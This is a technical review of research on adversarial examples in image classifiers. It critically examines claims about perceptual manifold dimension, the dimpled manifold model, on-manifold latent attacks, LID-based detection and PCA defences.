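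Pope and colleagues also tested whether dimension affects ordinary learning by training networks to distinguish generated images of two dog breeds. When the intrinsic dimension rose from 16 to 128, the networks needed more training images to reach a given test error, while enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference. This supports one premise of the geometric explanation, that ordinary learning depends on k and hardly at all on d. They didn't repeat the test with adversarial training, where the explanation predicts that d matters.

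### What Salvatore and colleagues found

| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 20–24 |
| Accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by CLIP, at CIFAR-10 size | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so it has no fixed classes. Salvatore and colleagues defined its perceptual manifold as the images whose similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a cat" is at least 0.6. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against such captions and noise about 0.25, so the set excludes almost every real photograph of a cat. At CLIP's full resolution, with d = 150,528, the set's participation ratio was about 135,000. It was just as high when they replaced the caption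 with a string of random letters. The participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single class.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension on both estimates. Salvatore and colleagues also measured the squared Euclidean distance between each sample and its starting noise. This distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional perceptual manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. When the samples started from photographs of other classes instead, the distances were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

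Nearly all the samples look like noise to a person. The exceptions come from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, from classes with ratios of 307 and 289. Even for the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples vary overlap with those of natural images only slightly more than chance would predict.

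The benchmark of 10 is more credible than an earlier, much higher measurement. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) put the participation ratio of a single CIFAR-10 class at about 260, which would mean that the most robust networks already match natural images on this measure. But they also found that about 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance, so the participation ratio can't exceed 98/0.9², or 121. The figure of 260 must therefore contain an error or come from a different calculation.

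### Distance to an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a solid m-dimensional ellipsoid to explain why a high-dimensional set should lie close to every image. They choose its centre at random in the unit cube and calculate the ellipsoid's expected distance from a random image.

Each coordinate of the image and of the centre has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference between them has variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has no thickness in d − m directions. Those directions contribute (d − m)/6 to the squared distance, however large the ellipsoid is. In the other m directions, the image is about √(m/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid were a ball of radius R, the image would be inside it when R exceeds √(m/6), and otherwise would miss it by the difference. Adding the two parts gives

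expected squared distance ≈ (d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

At d = 3,072, the squared distance to a very low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500. For a full-dimensional one, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. They drew the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3, but the formula then gives only 11. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with those semi-axes gives about 52, which confirms their figure of about 50. The formula's result is too low by a factor of nearly five because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball, which has no short axes.

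Neither figure is small compared with an attack's perturbation. A perturbation of at most 8/255 per colour value has a squared Euclidean length of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so an attacker couldn't reach an ellipsoid at a squared distance of 50. The toy model shows why distance falls as dimension rises, but even at full dimension it doesn't predict that standard networks are vulnerable.

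### The influence of the starting noise

Strictly speaking, all these perceptual manifolds have dimension d because, like the ε-tube, they contain full balls. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it exceeds 0.9 at one image, it also exceeds 0.9 throughout some small ball around that image. This is true of both the standard network and the most robust one, and also of people, who still see a cat after someone adds faint noise to a photograph of one. Comparing 3,060 with 10 therefore compares everything a network accepts with a collection of photographs, which is only a small part of what a person would accept.

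The participation ratio here measures the spread of the samples, which depends on where the sampling starts. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is d, apart from a small correction for sample size. For a million noise images, the ratio is about d/(1 + d/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and 130,800 at ImageNet size. The standard networks' ratios are almost exactly the same, at about 3,060 and just over 130,000, and CLIP's 135,000 is within 4% of the ImageNet-size noise value. A rough calculation of the distances between noise images puts their two-nearest-neighbour estimate close to 500 as well.

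Samples that barely move from their starting noise will get a high dimension score whatever the shape of the set they have entered, and the distance measurements show that standard networks' samples do stay close to the noise. Salvatore and colleagues also found that these samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, which they attribute to the perceptual manifold. But the samples would have the same spectrum if they had kept their starting noise. CLIP's identical scores for bedrooms and random letters could also reflect either the manifold or the leftover noise.

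The measured dimension depends on the starting images. For example, images of a single uniform colour form a three-dimensional family, with one dimension each for red, green and blue. Gradient ascent from those images would generally produce a set of at most three dimensions, even though the network and its perceptual manifold would be unchanged.

The claim about volume also goes beyond the measurements. Two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9, so the ten perceptual manifolds of a CIFAR-10 network never overlap. On average, each holds at most a tenth of the cube's volume, so they can't each fill nearly all of image space, even though each has a participation ratio near 3,060. A set can come close to every image while taking up very little volume, just as a fine mesh can come close to every point in a room.

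The short distances don't depend on any estimate of dimension. From almost any noise image or photograph, a small step takes a standard network to 90% confidence in any chosen class. This is close to restating the problem, because a small step from a photograph to a chosen class is a targeted adversarial example, and high dimension was supposed to explain why such steps exist.

### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

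A simpler explanation for the correlation across 18 networks may be that robustness lowers the measured dimension. A robust network's output changes slowly as the input changes, so gradient ascent has to change the input more before confidence reaches 0.9. The larger the change, the more the starting noise gives way to patterns that the network responds to strongly, which lowers the participation ratio. If so, training a network to have a lower dimension might not make it robust.

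The fixed threshold adds to the effect. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks have 60–70% confidence in the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often have 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore admits typical photographs for a standard network but excludes them for a robust one. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold relative to its usual confidence. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to change the optimiser or add noise or momentum to reach 0.9, mostly for the more robust networks, and they failed for two combinations of network and class.

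In some of their own results, robustness improves while the measured dimension stays high. One network with 43% robust accuracy has participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog figure is nearly the same as for a network with no robustness.

The measured distances are another difficulty for the manifold explanation. Gradient ascent travelled a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional perceptual manifolds, about 200 times the squared length of the longest permitted perturbation. Yet small perturbations still lower the accuracy of the leading network on RobustBench by about 20 points. An attacker only has to make a wrong class slightly more probable than the right one, which can happen far below 90% confidence. Gradient ascent may not have found the shortest route, so the true squared distances could be smaller. But if they are anywhere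 near 600, most of the remaining adversarial examples lie outside the perceptual manifolds, and the dimension of those manifolds can't explain them directly.

Fort and Ganguli had found a correlation with the opposite sign in earlier work with Cubuk and Schoenholz. They started from a training image of another class and chose a random flat subspace of m dimensions through it. They then adjusted the image within that subspace to raise the network's confidence in the target class. In a d-dimensional input space, two flat subspaces generally meet once their dimensions add up to d, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. The smallest m at which the search reliably reaches 50% confidence therefore gives an effective dimension of d − m for the region the network accepts as the target class. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, this dimension exceeded 3,000 for every class.

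Networks with a higher effective dimension were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Widening the network or enlarging the training set raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. Averaging the predictions of several networks was the one exception, because it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks or adversarially trained networks, so the two sets of results can both be true. Together, though, they show that better or more robust networks don't always have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds.

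The random-subspace method would be a useful check on the 2026 correlation because it doesn't depend on the spread of samples that began as noise. Testing causation directly would require training networks to lower the dimension without showing them adversarial examples, and then attacking them.

### Adversarial directions around one image

A perceptual manifold covers the whole input space, but an attacker stays within a small distance of one image. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which perturbing an image by a fixed Euclidean distance fools a network.

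Tramèr and colleagues treat the loss as linear near the image, so the effect of a perturbation of a given length depends only on how well it lines up with the gradient. Suppose a perturbation succeeds if its component along the gradient is at least a fraction β of its length. The squared components of perpendicular unit vectors along any one direction add up to at most 1, so at most 1/β² perpendicular perturbations can succeed, and no more than the input dimension d. They prove that this limit, rounded down to a whole number, can be reached. If β is 1/5, for example, there are 25 such directions.

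"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" found an average of 44 adversarial directions per image for a fully connected network on MNIST, with perturbations of length 5, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. A random perturbation of the same length within the space spanned by these directions fooled the original network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, the paper found only about 15 directions, two of which also fooled another network.

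These counts of directions grow with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget lowers β. Experiments with attacks confined to random subspaces show the same dependence. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that the success of PGD in a random m-dimensional subspace depends almost entirely on ε√(m/d) in the Euclidean norm, and on εm/d in the maximum norm. So an attack restricted to a random quarter of the dimensions needs twice the Euclidean budget, or four times the maximum-norm budget, to succeed as often. The Euclidean rule fits the finding in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) that a random m-dimensional subspace typically contains about √(m/d) of the gradient's length. All these results follow from a gradient that is large compared with the network's margin of safety, and don't require the perturbed data to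 lie on a surface of any particular dimension.

The ε-tube always has dimension d, which adversarial training can't reduce. A classifier that was robust and confident throughout the tube would therefore need perceptual manifolds of full dimension. If the set of images accepted as cats had only 20 dimensions, almost any perturbation of a cat photograph would leave the set. A better target for a robust network is a set that is thick enough to contain the tube but excludes noise and photographs of other classes. The participation ratio of this set could still be close to that of natural images, because a thin tube adds little variance.

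The measurements of perceptual manifolds therefore don't confirm the argument that the tube takes too much data to cover. They describe trained networks and don't distinguish training images from test images, so they can't explain the robust generalisation gap. Salvatore and colleagues didn't track the dimension during training, so they don't explain robust overfitting either. Their account also doesn't imply that a network must lose clean accuracy as its perceptual manifolds shrink.

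## Whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

The geometric explanation assumes both that the data manifold has high codimension and that the perturbations that fool a network mostly lead off the manifold, where the network has no natural images to learn from. If perturbations that stay on the manifold fool networks just as easily, the extra dimensions of the ε-tube are only part of the problem.

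Nearly all directions lead off the data manifold, so the evidence has to show that adversarial examples are damaging because they leave the manifold, not just that they leave it.

### A dimension score for single inputs

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated the dimension of the region around one input at a time. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If r₁ to rₛ are the distances from an input to its s nearest clean examples, in increasing order, the estimate is

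LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/s) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₛ) ].

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to score high because an attack can change all d coordinates, while clean images lie on a surface of dimension k. But the formula uses only clean images as neighbours, so the score depends on how far the input is from the clean data, regardless of the dimension of the region it has entered. For example, if the clean images are evenly spaced along a straight line, an input on the line scores about 1. Moving that input off the line by its original distance to the farthest counted neighbour raises the score to about 4.7.

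They computed the score at every layer of a network, using activations instead of pixel values and 20 neighbours for each image from a batch of 100. A simple classifier then used these scores to distinguish adversarial examples from clean and noisy images. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the classifier detected examples from this attack with an AUC of 98.94%, compared with 93.77% for the best earlier method. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial example above a random harmless image.

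Two details of the experiment make it weak evidence about the data manifold. On CIFAR-10, the scores clearly separated the two groups only at the network's final output, and were useless at the input and in the convolutional layers. The random noise in the noisy images was the same size as the adversarial perturbations and so moved the images about as far off the manifold, yet their output scores were almost identical to those of clean images. A high score probably means the network's output falls between the clusters of two classes.

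That would also explain why the detector failed against stronger attacks. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack so that the wrong class won by a wider margin. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 43%, even though they had trained the detector on the same attack at the same setting. With a wide margin, the output lies well inside the wrong class's cluster and looks ordinary. An attack that also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes reduced detection to 43% at the lowest confidence setting.

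Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on MNIST adversarial examples made against a different network. At the highest setting, one such attack fooled the target network on 98% of images, and the detector caught only 31% of them. Ma and colleagues had tried to defeat their own detector by adding the LID score to the attack's objective, and the attack failed at least 95% of the time. However, they used low-confidence examples. Lu and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed the detector in 2018 with high-confidence ones.

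### Distances to a known manifold

Measuring the distance from an adversarial example to the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers control the transformation, so the manifold for a given letter and font has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

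Stutz and colleagues attacked ordinary networks with PGD at ε = 0.3, then searched for the transformation whose image lay closest to each adversarial example. The closest image was almost always the original one, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

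Random noise would give nearly the same result. On average, only 6/784 of the noise's squared length lies along a six-dimensional surface, so its perpendicular component has 99.6% of its full length. For the 50-dimensional approximation, the figure is about 97%. The measurements confirm that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but they don't show that attacks point off the manifold any more than random noise does.

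### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a reason why networks should be especially vulnerable in directions perpendicular to the data manifold. They picture the images as a flat sheet floating halfway up a room, with patches of two classes arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a small network on such data, the decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the patches of one class and just above those of the other, rather than forming vertical walls between them.

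The dimpled manifold model divides training into two phases. In the clinging phase, misclassified examples pull the decision boundary towards the data manifold. If the boundary starts well above a part of the manifold that contains both classes, the misclassified examples pull it down, and the correctly classified ones have no effect. If it starts below, the misclassified examples pull it up. In the slower dimpling phase, training bends the boundary slightly around each patch of same-class examples so that the patch ends up on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's confidence changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold.

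A short perpendicular step then carries an image across the boundary. The step looks like noise rather than the other class because it is at right angles to the direction between the classes.

In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. If a dimple has depth h, an attack moves an image h to reach the boundary and perhaps another h past it. To classify the moved image correctly, the boundary must move back by about 2h, which makes the dimple about 3h deep. Neighbouring patches are no farther apart than before, so the boundary between them must be about three times as steep. Shamir and colleagues argue that this makes training harder and may cause the boundary to miss small clusters of images, which would lower clean accuracy.

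The model explains that loss, which the argument about covering the ε-tube does not. But it doesn't estimate how large the loss should be or imply that the loss is unavoidable. Vertical walls between the patches would be both accurate and robust, so the loss arises only because training tends to produce a different shape.

Shamir and colleagues also apply the model to an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trained a second network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack had made a first network predict. The second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. In the dimpled model, a picture of guacamole lies a distance h below the first network's boundary. The attack moves it up by 2h, to h above the boundary, and it is then labelled a cat. If the second network puts its boundary h below this "cat", the boundary is h above the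 original guacamole, where the first network had it.

The evidence for the two phases is clearest in two and three dimensions, where the decision boundary can be drawn. For a CIFAR-10 network, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. It dropped over the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts, but it was already small before training began. This result fits the theorem of Haldar and colleagues at least as well, because in their account the perpendicular weights are left over from the random initialisation and training does not remove them.

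Shamir and colleagues tested this more directly. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, to approximate the manifold around each test image. They then split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the predicted class, while the part along the manifold had hardly any effect on the prediction. But the part along the manifold did change the image in a visually meaningful way, in one case beginning to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

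They also ran PGD separately in each set of directions. The off-manifold attack needed only slightly larger perturbations than an unrestricted one, and the on-manifold attack needed much larger ones. Part of this difference comes from the number of directions. By the rule for random subspaces, an attack confined to k random directions needs a Euclidean perturbation about √(d/k) times as large as an unrestricted attack does. For the autoencoders, k is 10 to 100 times smaller than d, so the factor would be between 3 and 10 even if the manifold directions were no different from random ones.

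The results of Salvatore and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. Gradient ascent from random noise had to move much farther in their robust networks than in standard ones. Noise images are far from the data manifold, so adversarial training must also have changed the network's behavior far from any dimple. The lower confidence of robust networks explains some of the difference in distance, but probably not all of it. Shamir and colleagues leave open why the same perturbation often fools several networks. With thousands of perpendicular directions available, there is no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to be weak in the same one.

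The dimpled manifold model predicts that adversarially trained networks will remain vulnerable to on-manifold attacks. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which moves the boundary farther away in the perpendicular direction but leaves its distance along the manifold about the same.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Gilmer and colleagues had already found on-manifold adversarial examples on synthetic spheres. To look for them in real images, researchers need a way to move along a manifold that they can't write down. Generative models provide one. An encoder converts an image x into a short list of numbers z, called its latent code, and a decoder converts such codes back into images. The attack changes the code and leaves the pixels to the decoder:

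max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ η of L(θ, decoder(z + ζ), y).

Here ζ is the change to the code and η is the largest size allowed for that change. If the decoder produces only realistic images, the resulting image stays on the manifold.

An on-manifold adversarial example must keep its true class as well as lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues require that its original label still be the most probable under the true data distribution, even though the network gets it wrong. To enforce this, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a model of 8s should produce only 8s. Their attacks removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover. On-manifold adversarial examples were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones.

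Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared their test error with the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. This relationship was close on the synthetic letters and EMNIST, and looser on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where the generative models were poorer. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search.

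By contrast, the success rate of unrestricted PGD attacks on ordinarily trained networks barely changed as the test error fell. This is better evidence for the off-manifold premise than the distance measurements, because it shows that training on additional natural images reduces on-manifold failures but does little about the rest. However, a budget of 0.3 is large for networks without adversarial training, so the attacks may have succeeded too often for a small improvement to be visible. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbation needed and reached the same conclusion.

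If on-manifold failures are ordinary errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. It did on the synthetic letters, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Training on the most damaging shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image, chosen without a generative model, restored the gain on both datasets.

Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the clean accuracy of standard training on the synthetic letters. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is because adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, so the network has to learn about noise-like patterns as well as the letters. A factor of two is tiny compared with the numbers in the covering theorems, but it applies to clean accuracy rather than accuracy on the whole ε-tube.

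### Latent-space attacks on adversarially trained networks

Xiao and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable on the manifold, although they didn't derive the prediction from the dimpled model. They used PGD to attack CIFAR-10 networks in pixel space at ε = 8/255 and in the latent space of a generative model at η = 0.1. They trained networks against neither attack, one, or both.

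| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Against pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Against latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Against both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against pixel attacks raised accuracy under latent attacks by only five points, and training against latent attacks gave no protection against pixel attacks. MNIST and ImageNet showed the same pattern. On MNIST, the network trained against pixel attacks had only 15.53% accuracy under latent attacks. Training against both raised that accuracy to 96.03% without lowering accuracy under pixel attacks, so a single network can be robust to both.

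Xiao and colleagues take these results as evidence that on-manifold examples account for part of the poor performance of adversarial training. But the two columns of attack results are for different threat sets, since a small change to a latent code can change many pixels by more than 8/255. The latent-space attack also gets stronger as η increases, and Xiao and colleagues chose η by how good the generated images looked, so the table can't establish which kind of attack is more powerful.

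The figures also weaken the interpretation drawn from them. The network trained against pixel attacks withstood PGD on 50.18% of test images but latent attacks on only 8.51%, so at least 41% of the images survived PGD and failed under the latent attack. Unless PGD overlooked a successful perturbation, the latent attack changed each of these images by more than the 8/255 limit used in training. Those failures reflect weak protection against perturbations outside the trained threat set, and can't explain why the network misclassifies the other half of the images under perturbations within it.

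The results may also depend on the quality of the generative model. Xiao and colleagues report that theirs produced blurred CIFAR-10 images when they perturbed the codes, which is why they kept η small. A network trained on sharp photographs may misclassify blurred ones even without an attack, and the table doesn't report accuracy on images decoded without a perturbation. Blur may also be why latent training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, whereas Stutz and colleagues had found a gain on simpler images. On ImageNet, where Xiao and colleagues used a more powerful generator, latent training raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10%. The network trained against pixel attacks still had only 7.23% accuracy under latent attacks, compared with 38.88% under PGD, so blur is unlikely to fully explain why latent attacks succeed.

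More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common designs. One mixes the model's images with perturbations from attacks such as PGD, and the other uses a classifier's gradient to steer the denoising towards an image the classifier gets wrong. The first design can bring back the off-manifold perturbations that the diffusion model was supposed to exclude.

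Attacking the latent code of a diffusion model doesn't guarantee a realistic image either. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of attacks on face recognition, found that gradient steps can push the code away from the kind of noise the model was trained on. The later steps amplify the deviation into halos, patchy textures and double contours. Some attacks with "diffusion" in their name don't use a model of natural images at all. *AdvAD* (2025) follows the step-by-step diffusion procedure without a generative network. It limits the change to each pixel, but nothing in it keeps the result on the manifold.

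### Why adversarial training might neglect the manifold

Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the pattern in their table. They model two classes as Gaussian clouds that are mirror images of each other and share a covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvalues λᵢ of Σ are the variances along each cloud's principal directions. Directions with large variance represent the manifold, and directions with variance near zero lead off it.

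The learner estimates the mean μ and the covariance Σ by maximising the likelihood of the data, then classifies an input by the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. The part of its loss that an attacker can influence is

½ Σᵢ (uᵢ² / λᵢ),

where uᵢ is the input's deviation from the mean in direction i. Dividing by the variance makes a step of a given length far more damaging in a narrow direction than in a wide one. If a variance is exactly zero, any step in that direction makes the loss infinite. Attacks therefore concentrate on the narrow, off-manifold directions.

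Xiao and colleagues then solve for the covariance that adversarial training learns, in a version of the problem that limits the size of the perturbations on average. Each variance grows by the factor

½ + t + √(¼ + t), with t = 1/(Lλᵢ),

where L is a penalty on the size of the perturbation and falls as the attacker's budget rises. If L = 10, a variance of 1 grows by about 19%, while a variance of 0.01 grows almost fourteenfold. Since the classifier divides by the variance, it comes to rely much less on the narrow direction and about as much as before on the wide one. In this sense adversarial training protects off-manifold directions and neglects the manifold.

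For latent attacks, the generator stretches each step in proportion to the spread of the data. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, every variance along it grows by the same factor, and the off-manifold variances don't grow. This doesn't change the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x, so in the model latent training changes no classifications. On MNIST, however, it raised accuracy under latent attacks from 10.74% to 96.78%. The model doesn't reproduce this gain, although growth only along the manifold seems to match the finding that each kind of training protects only against its own attack.

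The mismatch arises because the loss measures how improbable an input is under the learned distribution, rather than how close the classifier is to choosing the wrong class. The model assigns zero probability to inputs off the manifold, so any step off it makes the loss infinite, even if the step has no effect on the classification. The bias toward off-manifold directions is therefore partly built into the model, and a network trained to classify won't necessarily have it.

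On real data, Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks had more variance than clean images in the directions where clean images vary least. Adding random noise to the images would do the same, because noise adds equal variance in every direction and the increase is most noticeable where there was little variance to begin with.

### A comparison at equal pixel distance

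Xiao and colleagues also devised an attack that avoids the unequal budgets. They computed the covariance matrix of each class's training images and confined the perturbation to its top eigenvectors, the directions in which the images vary most. A second attack used the bottom eigenvectors instead. Both attacks had a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so their success rates can be compared.

Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, an attack restricted to the 500 directions in which natural images vary most reduced accuracy to 12%, and one restricted to the 500 in which they vary least reduced it to 22%. An unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. The network was vulnerable in both sets of directions, but somewhat more so in the first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that off-manifold directions are the main weakness.

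The corresponding figures for the adversarially trained network are unreliable. The paper reports an accuracy of 58.74% for the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% for the top 1,000, which would make the off-manifold attack stronger. This contradicts the paper's heading and conclusion, so the two figures are probably swapped. Both are also below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack with the same stated budget. An unrestricted attack can use any perturbation available to a restricted one, so at equal budgets it should lower accuracy at least as much. Either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack missed many adversarial examples.

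The top eigenvectors also approximate the manifold only roughly, because 500 or 1,000 directions are far more than any estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension. And because the manifold is curved, adding one of these eigenvectors to a photograph of a frog usually produces a frog with a faint pattern over it, not another natural photograph.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a well-designed on-manifold attack with a bounded norm might improve adversarial training. It would also answer their original question of whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. If on-manifold changes of no more than 8/255 per colour value caused most of an adversarially trained network's failures, the off-manifold premise would be wrong for such networks, whose performance it is meant to explain. If they caused few, the remaining failures would have to come from perturbations that leave the manifold.

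## What happens when off-manifold directions are removed

If the extra dimensions of the ε-tube cause adversarial training's failures, a network should become robust once attackers can no longer exploit them. Researchers have closed off these dimensions almost completely on synthetic images, and robustness returned. The same idea has worked much less well on real images.

### Curves with a known manifold

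In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks to decide whether a curve crosses itself. In their SineNet dataset, a random sum of sine waves sets the positions of 100 points along each curve. A program computes the true label from those points and draws them as a 60 × 60 greyscale image. Each image has d = 3,600 coordinates but depends on only 200 numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the points, so k is at most 200. An attack can stay exactly on this manifold by changing the sine waves, and the program can then recompute the true label.

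They trained an ordinary network on 66 million of these images, about 55 times as many as in the ImageNet training set. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly. A pixel attack with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. An attack confined to the manifold never reduced accuracy below 94.8% at any of the nine sizes they tried. The curves on which this attack succeeded tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes and looked ambiguous to people too.

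This is better evidence for the off-manifold premise than the latent attacks of Xiao and colleagues, because the manifold is exact and the on-manifold attack was not effective at any budget. Its weakness is that the attack ignored the true label while searching, so larger steps often moved a curve across the true boundary, where the network's new answer was correct. An attack that stopped just short of the boundary might find more errors.

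Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training images, which thickens the manifold in every direction. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, eliminating 92% of the errors. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, and therefore along any single direction. A perturbation of length 0.15 moves an image less than two standard deviations, into a region with plenty of training examples.

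The network became robust even though the noisy images fill all 3,600 dimensions, so high dimension alone doesn't prevent robustness. The network also generalised well from far fewer examples than the covering bound requires, as adversarially trained networks do on photographs.

The task did become harder at a higher resolution. With 120 × 120 pixels, an attack needs a length of 0.30 to change each pixel by as much as before, and an attack of that length reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats attribute this to the growing volume around the manifold, which takes more data to learn. But if the noise per pixel stayed at 0.08, the longer perturbation also reaches almost four standard deviations along its direction, where training examples are rare. At the original length of 0.15, accuracy rose to 96.50%. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the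 higher dimension or the longer perturbation made the task harder.

They also acknowledge that noise training had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where data is scarcer and some labels are debatable.

### Discarding dimensions of the input

With real images, the simplest way to remove directions is to drop them from the input. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed doing this with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping only the K directions in which the training images vary most.

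The argument for this defence is that linear classifiers, as in the Gaussian model of Xiao and colleagues, tend to be most sensitive along low-variance directions, which attacks exploit. Removing the low-variance components stops attacks from using those directions and should reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the defence on MNIST. They trained 26 small, fully connected networks on between 9 and all 784 components, and measured the average Euclidean size of the perturbation needed to make each network choose a particular wrong class. The most robust network used 25 components, and fooling it required perturbations nearly three times as large as those that fooled the network using all 784.

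That is less than one would expect even if the discarded directions were no more vulnerable than the others. Under the rule for random subspaces, an attack confined to 25 of 784 directions should need perturbations √(784/25) ≈ 5.6 times as long. But the rule applies to a fixed network, and Carlini and Wagner trained a new one for each K. A network with only 25 components may depend more heavily on each.

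The gain also disappeared with a better type of network. An undefended convolutional network was more accurate and more robust than the 25-component network. Carlini and Wagner then projected the images onto their main components, converted them back into pixels and trained a convolutional network on them. This network was no more robust than one trained on unaltered images, although the projection had discarded most of the directions.

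Carlini and Wagner also examined an earlier observation that adversarial images have unusual values in the low-variance components. They found this on MNIST, but only because the border pixels of real digits are almost always 0 and attacks change them. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images in these components.

Dimension reduction has given inconsistent results elsewhere. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested PCA on time-series data. Keeping half of the components made the classifier more robust, but keeping about a quarter or about four-fifths made it less robust. If every off-manifold direction added to the vulnerability, discarding about a fifth of the components should have helped.

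The most relevant test combined PCA with adversarial training. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that a PCA layer at the input lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks were of an unusual type, and the experimenters widened them to compensate for the smaller input. If adversarial training performs poorly because perturbed data has too many dimensions, reducing the input dimension should have helped.

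*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) argues for sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels. This could help without lowering the dimension any further, because an attack can shift a sparse component less. Under a maximum-norm attack of size ε, a unit-length component that uses 784 pixels equally can shift by up to 28ε, while one that uses 49 pixels equally can shift by only 7ε.

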